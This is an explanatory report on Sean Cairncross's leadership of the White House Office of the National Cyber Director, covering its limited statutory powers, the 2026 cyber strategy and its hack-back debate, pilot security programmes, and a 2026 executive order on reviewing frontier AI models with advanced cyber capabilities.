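# Sean Cairncross and the Office of the National Cyber Director in Trump's second term

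## The office and how Cairncross came to lead it

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the United States government. Sean Cairncross, a lawyer and former Republican Party official, led it from August 2025 until 19 November 2026, when Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was stepping down. The Senate must confirm the National Cyber Director, who heads the office and serves only as long as the president wants. Congress gave the director many duties but very little power to give orders.

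### Why Congress created the office

The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator before it had the Office of the National Cyber Director. President George W. Bush named a single White House aide to the post to manage the government's cyber work, and Barack Obama kept it, according to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the job included coordinating agencies' efforts and managing how the Pentagon carried out its defensive operations and its offensive ones, which enter, disrupt or damage an adversary's computer systems. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished the post in May 2018, just after its holder, Rob Joyce, left. A spokesman for the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum and staff for security policy, defended the move as a way to streamline management, according to CBS News'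 *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated*.

Two years later the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress had set up to plan against major cyberattacks, proposed a replacement. Its *CSC Final Report* (2020) called for a National Cyber Director established by statute, so that a president could not abolish the post through reorganisation. Three commissioners, Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020), argued for the post before a House committee that July in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*. Congress then included the proposal in the annual defence act, which it enacted over Trump's veto at the New Year, as Grotto (2021) notes in *How to Make the National Cyber Director Position Work*.

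Costello and Montgomery (2021), who answered questions about the new post on behalf of the commission's staff in *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, thought the office was only partly a rebuke to Bolton. Earlier presidents had also let the coordinator's job rise and fall in importance, and some had left it empty. But Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded a technology policy group, called the new post "a huge overreaction" in remarks that The Washington Times (2021) quoted. He said Joe Biden's team had asked Congress not to create it because they planned to appoint a deputy national security adviser for cyber instead. They went ahead with that appointment anyway, so another senior cyber official was already working in the White House when the first National Cyber Director arrived.

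### What the director may and may not do

Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the director:

- serves as the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, including efforts to "understand and deter malicious cyber activity";
- advises the NSC and the agencies on the national cyber strategy, then leads the coordination of its implementation;
- reviews agencies' annual budget proposals and advises their heads whether the proposals fit the strategy;
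- prepares the government's plans for responding to major cyberattacks, and makes sure that agencies rehearse them;
- consults companies, in support of the agencies that already work with them;
- reports to Congress every year on threats and on how well the strategy is working.

Some of the director's powers are weaker than they look. Jim Langevin, one of the three commissioners who testified in 2020, wanted a director with "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government". Congress enacted a right to review and advise. A director who thinks a department is spending too little on security can tell the department so, but then needs the president or the budget office to act. Similarly, Congress put the director in charge of coordinating the strategy's implementation but let the president choose who drafts it.

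Nothing in the section changes the authority of any agency head. The director may not direct or interfere with a criminal or national security investigation, an operation to disrupt hackers, a military operation, diplomatic activity or an intelligence operation. These limits matter for deterrence, which means discouraging attacks by making adversaries expect to lose more than they would gain. The director can advise the president on deterrence, but others control most of the means of imposing those losses.

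The director can also issue regulations, a power that Costello and Montgomery call rare among White House offices. The regulations may only carry out the director's own functions, which are mostly advice and coordination. The director may hire up to 75 people outside the usual federal rules on employment and pay, and may borrow staff from agencies.

### Who does what

ONCD is much smaller than the agencies it coordinates. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, hospitals and banks whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. Under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* section, CISA also houses a centre for exchanging threat information with companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic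 intelligence. Cyber Command directs and synchronises the military's operations in cyberspace, as Rudd told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. He was the nominee to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, which share a single head.

| Body | Its part | What the National Cyber Director can do |
|---|---|---|
| NSC | Brings agencies together on national security, including offensive cyber operations | Take part when cybersecurity is on the agenda; join its top committee if the president agrees |
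| CISA | Handles civilian defence day to day | Recommend changes, and press other agencies to cooperate with CISA |
| Office of Management and Budget | Assembles the president's budget | Review agencies' cyber spending plans and advise on them |
| NSA | Runs intelligence operations | Learn of operations at the president's discretion, but not direct them |
| Cyber Command | Runs military operations | The same |

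Costello and Montgomery assigned strategy to the national cyber director and operations to CISA. They expected the two to be allies, because CISA has trouble persuading other departments to follow its lead and a White House official might do better. They gave the director no part in coordinating offensive or intelligence operations, but wanted the director to know about them, since an adversary might retaliate and the people defending American networks would need warning.

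ONCD's boundary with the NSC was the least settled. Cybersecurity Dive reported that under Biden, ONCD worked on defence and left offence and deterrence to the NSC. Much of that division was habit. The statute bars the director from running operations but includes deterrence among the subjects on which the director advises, so a director with the president's backing could claim a larger role in it.

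### Why influence depends on the president

Costello and Montgomery argued that legislation alone did not give the director enough power to do the job. Congress, they wrote, had deliberately assigned functions but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president", because it seldom tells presidents how to use their advisers. They pointed out that the two most powerful people on the White House staff, the chief of staff and the national security adviser, owe their influence to convention and to their closeness to the president. They expected the National Cyber Director's influence, especially on policy, to depend on the same things. The president could supply some of the missing authority by signing executive orders.

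The statute supports their view, and they had inside knowledge of how the office was designed. DeBacker (2021) reached a similar view from the president's side in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, arguing that the president has wide latitude to define the post because it has no independent legal authority. If that is right, a well-connected director with little technical knowledge, such as Cairncross, whom Trump chose in 2025, might get more done than an expert whom the president ignores.

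### The nominee

Trump nominated Cairncross in February 2025. In the first Trump administration, Cairncross was senior adviser to the White House chief of staff and sat in for the chief on the National Security Council's senior committees. From 2019 he ran the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign aid agency that works on economic growth in poorer countries. He was also chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee over two presidential cycles. Cairncross wrote in *Opening Statement For the Nomination of Sean Cairncross* that he first dealt with hacking at the committee, where he worked with the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

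None of these was a cybersecurity job, as MeriTalk pointed out when the White House announced the nomination. By contrast, Chris Inglis, the first director, had spent 28 years at the NSA and risen to deputy director, its highest civilian post, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021). He had also served on the Solarium Commission. Harry Coker, who followed him, had been the NSA's executive director after decades in the Navy and the CIA.

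People who knew the office were less troubled by this than one might expect. *Stakeholders see opportunity for Trump NCD nominee Cairncross to leverage connections* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Jake Braun, a former acting deputy director, as saying that Cairncross would bring "political juice" to a post with limited statutory authority. On 2 June, 24 former officials and industry figures endorsed him in a letter to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC). *HSGAC Letter of Support for Sean Cairncross NCD* (Barnes, Billington, Bossert et al., 2025) praised his management record, his White House service and his feel for politics "at the highest levels of government", but did not credit him with technical skill. The signatories included Inglis, executives from the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, and Montgomery, who had written four years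 earlier that the director's influence would depend on the president's confidence.

### The hearing and the vote

Cairncross appeared before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 5 June 2025, in a 73-minute hearing with nominees for other posts (*Nomination of Hon. Sean Cairncross, Robert Law, James Percival, Kevin Rhodes*, 2025). Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat, opened by asking what Cairncross would do first if a foreign adversary were attacking federal networks through a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders had not known about. Cairncross said he would work with the NSC and CISA to establish the damage and how fast agencies could patch the flaw, keep companies informed, and then decide how to respond. It was a reasonable answer for a coordinator, with little technical detail.

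Peters then said the previous two directors had extensive cybersecurity experience and asked how Cairncross would make up for not having any. "It's true I do not have a technical background in cyber," Cairncross replied. He said he had been "on the user side" when foreign states attacked the systems of organisations he ran, and had managed thousands of people and billions of dollars. He said he would put the right people in the right jobs "and take their advice". His case therefore rested heavily on the quality of the staff he could hire and keep.

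The sharper exchanges were about CISA's budget, which the administration wanted to cut by $495 million, according to Elissa Slotkin, the other Democrat from Michigan. The Record's *Trump's national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* (2025) put the cut at $451 million. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked why spending should fall if attacks were growing, as Cairncross had just told him. Cairncross talked instead about penalising adversaries. Slotkin warned him that after a spectacular attack he would be "left holding the bag". Cairncross neither defended nor criticised the cut. A nominee could hardly do otherwise, but the exchange showed a drawback of relying on closeness to the president. The law requires the director to judge whether agencies' budgets fit the strategy, and a director whose influence rests on the president's confidence has good reason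 not to contest the president's own cuts.

Cairncross did promise Peters that he would work to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat data and was due to expire that September. In his written answers after the hearing, which Frazier quotes, he called for "robust information exchange to illuminate the battlefield" between government and companies, and said he would look for obstacles to it. His opening statement had set out four aims for the office: a few concrete targets rather than trying to do everything, closer work with companies, simpler regulation, and better integration with the NSC and CISA. The first aim included "active defense measures", an early sign that he did not intend to leave everything beyond passive defence to the NSC.

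The committee approved him by 11 votes to 1 on 30 June (Kilbride, 2025, *Business Meeting on June 30, 2025*). Peters and two other Democrats voted yes, Slotkin voted no, and three more Democrats registered opposition by proxy. The full Senate confirmed him by 59 to 35 on 2 August (The Record, *Sean Cairncross confirmed as national cyber director*). At his hearing, he had offered few answers to specific cybersecurity questions and had instead expressed a general wish for more offensive operations, according to the same story.

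Public criticism of him went little further than that, and the case for him was better developed. Nicholas Leiserson, who had helped write the office's founding law as a congressional aide and later worked there under Biden, made that case in CyberScoop's *New National Cyber Director Cairncross faces challenges on policy, bureaucracy, threats*. He said the ideal director would have both deep technical knowledge and political skill, but such people are "hard to come by". The office had already had technical experts, and now it had someone who would have "an easy time navigating the West Wing". But someone still has to judge how serious a new threat is, and Cairncross would have to rely on his staff or other agencies for that.

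The office's record gave Leiserson some support. At the end of August, Montgomery and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, set Cairncross five urgent tasks, beginning with making ONCD the government's central coordinator on cyber. Both had campaigned for the office's creation, but they now conceded that it "has not performed up to expectations" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge*) and singled out its failure to make federal cyber policy coherent. Two directors with NSA careers had failed to do so, but this is weak evidence that expertise matters less than access, because both had also served under a president who kept a rival cyber adviser at the NSC.

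## The March 2026 cyber strategy: deterrence, offence and the role of companies

Cairncross gave his first public speech as director on 9 September 2025, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. He said the government had become better at detecting and repairing intrusions but still lacked "strategic coherence and direction", according to The Record's *New cyber director Cairncross calls on industry to help put 'America First'* (2025). He promised a strategy that would shift the risk of operating in cyberspace from Americans to their adversaries.

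The Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which ONCD took the lead in writing, aimed to move responsibility for security from individuals to more powerful institutions such as companies, as CyberScoop noted in its account of the speech. Cairncross wanted to shift the burden to attackers instead. He singled out China and said he would "explore concepts of operation" that made use of companies' abilities, according to Government Executive's *'Whole-of-nation' effort needed to deter nation-state hackers*. The phrase was vague, but officials and executives had already discussed whether the government could license companies to hack Chinese targets, much as it once licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels.

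### The law Cairncross wanted renewed

His most concrete request at Billington was for Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, which was due to expire in three weeks. Congress missed the deadline, and the law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers then revived it until 30 January 2026 (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). It lapsed again for a few days before Trump signed another extension on 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill has since moved the expiry date from the end of September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

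The main obstacle to a long-term renewal of the information-sharing law is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee that approved Cairncross. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Paul will not support a long renewal without new limits on CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the House's text.

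Trump's cyber officials had also pressed for a simple extension. Cairncross's White House connections were supposed to be his great advantage, but they were not enough to win over a committee chairman from the president's own party.

### What the strategy contains

The administration published the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March 2026. It has six "pillars":

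1. Shape adversary behaviour. The government will use both defensive and offensive cyber operations, break up criminals' infrastructure and cut off their ways of cashing out. It will create incentives for companies to help, and wants allies to carry a fair share of the cost.
2. Promote "common sense" regulation. It will simplify cybersecurity and data rules, "address liability", and bring regulators and industry closer together, while stressing Americans' right to privacy.
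3. Modernise federal networks. Agencies will move to cloud services, to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and to zero-trust designs, which check users and devices continually instead of trusting whoever is already inside. They will also hunt constantly for intruders, and the government will make it easier for new suppliers to sell to it.
4. Secure critical infrastructure. The government will identify and harden the most important systems, move away from adversaries' products, and plan for quick recovery. States and local authorities will have a larger role, as a complement to federal work and not a replacement for it.
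5. Stay ahead in emerging technologies, meaning AI, quantum computing and cryptocurrencies.
6. Build a workforce, by drawing on universities, vocational schools, companies and venture capital.

AI comes up in three of the six pillars. The third has agencies adopting AI tools to defend their networks, and the fourth lists data centres alongside the energy grid and hospitals. In the fifth, which goes furthest, the administration commits to securing the whole "AI technology stack", including data centres, and the data, infrastructure and models on which American leadership in AI depends. It also promises tools that "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, and diplomacy against foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users.

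Under that pillar, the government will adopt and promote agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to "securely scale network defense and disruption". An agent that patches the government's own machines can do damage at home if it makes a mistake, while one that disrupts someone else's network can damage a bystander's or provoke a foreign state. The strategy contains no rule on when a person must approve such a disruption. That question belongs to the approval process for offensive operations, which a classified 2018 memorandum governs and which the administration reportedly planned to update, according to Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*.

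The passages on securing AI are equally short on detail. They do not define a secure model or a secure data centre, or make anyone responsible for checking that they are secure. Trump's June executive order on AI covered some of the same subjects.

### How it differs from the 2023 strategy

The strategy is five pages long, which makes it the shortest American cybersecurity strategy in a decade, according to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026). It contains no budget or deadlines and assigns no tasks to any named agency, including ONCD.

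Trump's strategy departs from Biden's approach to regulation, but by less than its language suggests. Biden's officials were more willing to impose duties on companies and utilities, but they also sought public comment on the burden of cyber regulation, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes. Trump's strategy treats that burden as the main problem but names no rule that the government will repeal or merge, so companies could not tell from it which of their obligations would change.

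The 2026 strategy differs most from the 2023 one on offence. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) saw a more aggressive posture in the new strategy and a different role for companies. In 2023 the government wanted companies to collaborate against malicious actors and build more secure products, but now it seemed to want them to confront attackers themselves. CRS also found that every pillar of the new strategy mirrored earlier policy. It traced the first to the "layered cyber deterrence" of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which also proposed ONCD. CRS could not tell whether the administration would ask for new powers or money for offensive work.

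### May companies attack their attackers?

Most of the argument over the strategy has concerned a promise in the first pillar to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The Congressional Research Service compared this to hack-back, in which a private company itself takes action inside its attackers' systems. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the same comparison in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) and opposed the idea. Cooper and colleagues, lawyers in private practice, considered the promise a substantial shift in policy but noted that it did not authorise anything.

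An example helps separate what is already legal from what is not. Suppose criminals steal a company's files, and its security team traces the files to a server the gang rents from a hosting firm in Germany.

The company can already block traffic from the server and set up decoy machines on its own network to study the gang's methods. It can give the server's address to other companies and the government, with legal protection as long as the 2015 information-sharing law is in force. It can also call the FBI. CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense* quotes Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, as saying that each of the bureau's coordinated operations against foreign hackers' capabilities began with a victim coming forward. Finally, the company can bring a civil action, as Microsoft and Google have both done to disrupt online crime, according to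 Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

The company cannot legally break into the server to delete the files or knock the machine offline. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one intentionally, with no general exception for victims. It also lets injured parties sue. Most states and Germany have similar laws. The federal act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but no court has decided whether that covers a company working on their behalf. Cooper and colleagues think it very unlikely to cover a company acting on its own.

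Some techniques fall in between. For example, a company can hide a beacon in its files, code that signals its location if someone steals them. The company plants the beacon on its own network, but the code runs on the thief's machine and sends data back without permission. The company might argue that the thief consented by taking the file, but relying on that argument would be legally risky.

The president cannot remove these obstacles with an executive order. Congress would have to change the federal act. Even a firm promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would leave the company exposed to civil suits, state prosecutors and German law. In 2017 Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced a bill to give companies a defence against prosecution for some of these measures. In the current Congress, David Schweikert of Arizona has proposed letting the president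 issue letters of marque, the licences once given to privateers, against cybercriminals. His bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Any such law would have to settle the questions that the Congressional Research Service listed as still open, and the German server shows why they are hard:

- Who vets the company, and how?
- Who confirms that the server is a proper target? The gang may have hijacked it from a clinic.
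- Which tools may the company use? Deleting its own stolen files is one thing, and wiping the whole machine is another.
- What protection from liability does it get if it makes a mistake?
- What part do insurers play?
- What risks do the company and the country run if, for instance, the gang turns out to work for a foreign government that retaliates?

Supporters of a larger role for companies reasonably point out that technology companies are highly skilled and often see attacks before the government does. That is a reason to use their knowledge, but it does not show that they should act alone. Opponents also doubt that hack-back would achieve much, because criminal groups have recovered from coordinated police takedowns.

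Cairncross took the narrower view of companies' role. At an event held by Auburn University's McCrary Institute later in March, he said he wanted companies to tell the government what they saw so that it could respond sooner, and that he was not talking about them "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign". According to The Record, his colleague Lind said more bluntly that bringing in companies "does not mean hack back" or letters of marque. This disappointed some hopes for privateering. Defense One (2026) reported that executives and officials had by then spent a year considering the idea in closed meetings.

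Cairncross's explanation fits "identify" better than "disrupt". If companies only pass on information, the government or the courts do all the disrupting, and the strategy could have said so. His account also makes the promised incentives depend heavily on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress renews a few months at a time. His explanation isn't binding, and the strategy's wording would allow a later director to read it more aggressively, although criminal law would still restrict what companies could do.

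### The cybercrime order and the missing action plan

On the day the strategy came out, Trump also signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026), which is far more specific than the strategy. It gave five cabinet members 60 days to review how the government fights foreign criminal groups that defraud Americans online. They had 120 days, until 4 July, to send the president a plan naming the groups behind scam centres and proposing how to dismantle them. The plan also had to create a unit in the government's National Coordination Center to manage that work. The attorney general had 90 days to recommend a programme for compensating victims with money seized from the criminals.

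The order also directs the secretary of state to demand that foreign governments act against such groups on their territory. Countries that tolerate them are to face consequences, which could include reduced aid, sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit diplomats. This is the clearest case of the deterrence Cairncross had promised, since it threatens specific penalties for a fairly well-defined failure, and none of them involves hacking. In line with his account of companies' role, the order also calls for using their intelligence and technical skill to help the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security trace and disrupt criminals.

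ONCD has a small role. The five cabinet members must consult it, but they coordinate with the president's homeland security adviser, who passes the plan to the president.

Cairncross had said the strategy would come with an action plan, but none had appeared by 11 March, when the Congressional Research Service wrote that the plan might show how Trump's approach differed from earlier ones. On 1 December, ONCD's news page on the White House website still listed only the strategy and Cairncross's confirmation. That is weak evidence that the office never published a plan, because the page also omits the two pilot programmes that the office did launch.

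### Water in Texas, hospitals in South Carolina

The pilots are the most tangible thing ONCD itself has produced since the strategy. Cairncross launched Project Watershed 250 in San Antonio on 31 August 2026. For six months, technology companies are helping Texas water utilities for free by staging attacks to test their defences, then repairing weaknesses and installing security tools, some of which use AI. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. ONCD oversees the project with Texas Cyber Command, a state agency founded in 2025. CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency are the federal partners.

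At the launch, Governor Greg Abbott spoke of an Iranian-backed attack on 30 water systems in 12 states and said many rural providers could not afford to protect themselves. Biden's Environmental Protection Agency had required security audits, but it withdrew the rule after several Republican states challenged it in court, according to CyberScoop's *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector*. A voluntary scheme avoids that legal dispute but reaches only the utilities that come forward, and those with no security staff may be the least likely to do so.

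The other difficulty is scale, as Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot*. The announcement gives no figure for how many will take part and no target for judging the result.

In late October ONCD extended the model to rural hospitals in South Carolina as Project Lifeline 250, another free six-month program (DiMolfetta, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, 2026). A hospital in Newberry was chosen for the pilot (Greenville Business Magazine, *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, 2026). The partners also want to learn which tools would suit hospitals nationwide (Muoio, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, 2026).

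Neither pilot has results to judge yet. The Texas pilot runs until about the end of February 2027 and the South Carolina one until late April. Even good results would not settle who will pay for the work once the companies stop doing it for free.

### What the critics and supporters made of it

The most serious complaint about the strategy is that the administration was cutting the resources needed to carry it out. It had cut CISA's workforce by about a third. According to Cooper and colleagues, it had also obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while taking roughly $1.2 billion from civilian defence. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, called the gap between these cuts and the stated ambitions the strategy's central tension. The objection is hard to dismiss because four of the six pillars depend mainly on defensive or administrative work, much of it the kind that CISA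 does.

The strategy presents its six pillars as priorities that later policies will turn into action and spending, which is the administration's answer to complaints about the lack of detail. On those terms, a short document is defensible. Officials across the government may read five pages, and Cairncross had told the Senate that he preferred a few concrete targets to trying everything. But the pillars are too broad to count as concrete targets, and the lack of detail is justified only if the later policies follow. The cybercrime order came immediately, but the strategy gives no comparable instructions for regulation or the workforce.

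The strategy is also vague about whom it means to deter. It praises American operations against Iran and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro but does not mention China or Russia, although Cairncross had spoken openly about China at Billington. It does not explain which attacks would bring which response. Some uncertainty can be useful, because an adversary who knows the exact limit can work just below it. But on the day of the Billington speech, Cairncross told an audience that "we can't be ambiguous" in deterring attackers.

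The strategy's general aim had broader support than the document itself. *National Cyber Director Cairncross Is Right to Emphasize Preemptive Cyber Defense* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, had welcomed the turn towards imposing consequences on attackers, while conceding that the idea was not entirely new. It had also urged Cairncross to modernise the 2015 information-sharing law. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, argued that hackers who expect no response will carry on. He said the response need not be a cyberattack, "but it has to hurt". He and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had sponsored an amendment requiring the secretary of defence, not ONCD, to write a deterrence strategy.

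There is less evidence that the strategy gave ONCD more authority. It added no formal power to the office, and the order signed the same day gave the work of punishing cybercriminals to others. Cairncross did become the administration's public voice on what companies may do to hackers, a subject that Biden's ONCD had largely left to the NSC, and he persuaded two states and more than a dozen companies to join his pilots.

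## The June 2026 executive order on AI and the office's part in it

The March strategy included a commitment to secure AI but did not assign the work to anyone. That work became urgent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software.

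Frazier notes that some cybersecurity experts thought the alarm over such models was premature, but several members of the administration decided that the threat already called for action.

### From Mythos to the signing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the administration to take the new models seriously. Politico reported, in a passage Frazier quotes, that Bessent was concerned Cairncross "was not moving swiftly enough" on risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system.

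The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing new models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements under Biden. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by early May the center had completed dozens of evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Bessent's side wanted something broader, and officials drafted an executive order.

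Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had already left his post as the administration's AI and crypto czar, reportedly talked him out of it. According to Frazier, Sacks argued that the labs were already cooperating with the government before they released models, and that the order might slow American companies when they were only narrowly ahead of China's. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew about the postponement in advance.

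Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed the order in private. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The maximum length of the government's early look at a new model fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final text also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument.

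### Who does what under the order

Executive Order 14409 concerns frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. It creates a category of "covered frontier models", which a classified benchmarking process will identify by their advanced cyber capabilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

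| Task | Lead | National Cyber Director's part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None | 2 July |
| Defend military systems | Pentagon | None | 2 July |
| Defend civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Gives advice | 2 July |
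| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Gives advice | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | Coordinates with the budget office | 2 July |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | Office of Personnel Management | None | 1 August |
| Develop the benchmarks | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Gives advice | 1 August |
| Make the determination on covered models | NSA director | Gives advice | No date |
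| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Gives advice | 1 August |
| Prosecute people who use AI to hack | Attorney general | None | No date |

The National Cyber Director leads none of this work, but on the benchmarks and the framework the agencies must consult "the White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director". This unusual wording meant that Cairncross spoke for Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as well as for his own small office, which probably made his advice harder to ignore. The role also fit his career, since he had once filled in for another chief of staff.

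CISA's role has the most legal force because it can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. For hospitals, banks and utilities, it can only offer help, which may include access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". ONCD later pursued a similar aim through its Texas and South Carolina pilots.

Funding was another weak point. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

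Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security that took up another promise of the March strategy, to protect data centres. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to work on this with industry, in consultation with the president's science adviser. The Congressional Research Service's summary does not list the National Cyber Director among these officials.

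### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American lab is developing a model named Heron, and its engineers notice that it can break into test networks with little help.

The lab may ask the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model, but it does not have to. If it asks, officials measure Heron against the classified benchmarks and share their assessment with the lab as they think appropriate. The NSA director decides whether Heron is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. The order names the National Cyber Director at no other stage of Heron's progress, and the National Cyber Director cannot overrule the NSA.

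Suppose Heron qualifies and the lab wants to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. The lab and the government choose these partners together. The lab can let the government use Heron from 1 September, under rules that protect the lab's trade secrets. This 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer for it. A bank that uses Heron to find flaws in its own software could report them to the clearinghouse, which checks that they are real, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the patches.

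If officials decide in late September that Heron is too dangerous to release, the order gives them no way to stop the release. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. The lab can also skip the process without penalty. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the dangers.

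### Export controls and a secret framework

The government soon used other powers to stop a model. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that, Isenstadt and Curi write, "effectively scrubbed" Anthropic's models from the internet. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The restriction was temporary, and the company has since released newer models to the public. But it came within weeks of an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, and labs would have had reason to hesitate before showing the government their next models.

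Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after the controls took effect. These meetings are the clearest reported case of him dealing directly with a lab over a specific problem, though Isenstadt and Curi do not report what they achieved. His head of policy, Thomas Lind, had left in June, so Cairncross had less expert help from his own staff for the meetings.

The clearinghouse seems to have arrived about two weeks late. In mid-July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

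The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through it with staff from large technology companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy then told Politico that it exempted open-weight models, whose inner parameters anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). These models were less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to examine the more capable models first. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the case for checking them before release will become stronger as they improve.

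In September a coalition from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy helped the big companies that had read the rules, since open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 6 October the text was still secret, and two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The order calls for the benchmarks to be classified, which makes sense because published tests could help hackers or let labs train their models to pass them, but it does not call for the framework to be classified.

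*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages a voluntary review process that has covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is hard to tell how much these reviews result from the order and how much from earlier testing agreements. Either way, Commerce is now running the reviews, although the order's framework gives it only an advisory role.

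### The labs' commitment and Cairncross's position

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its four commitments centre on independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

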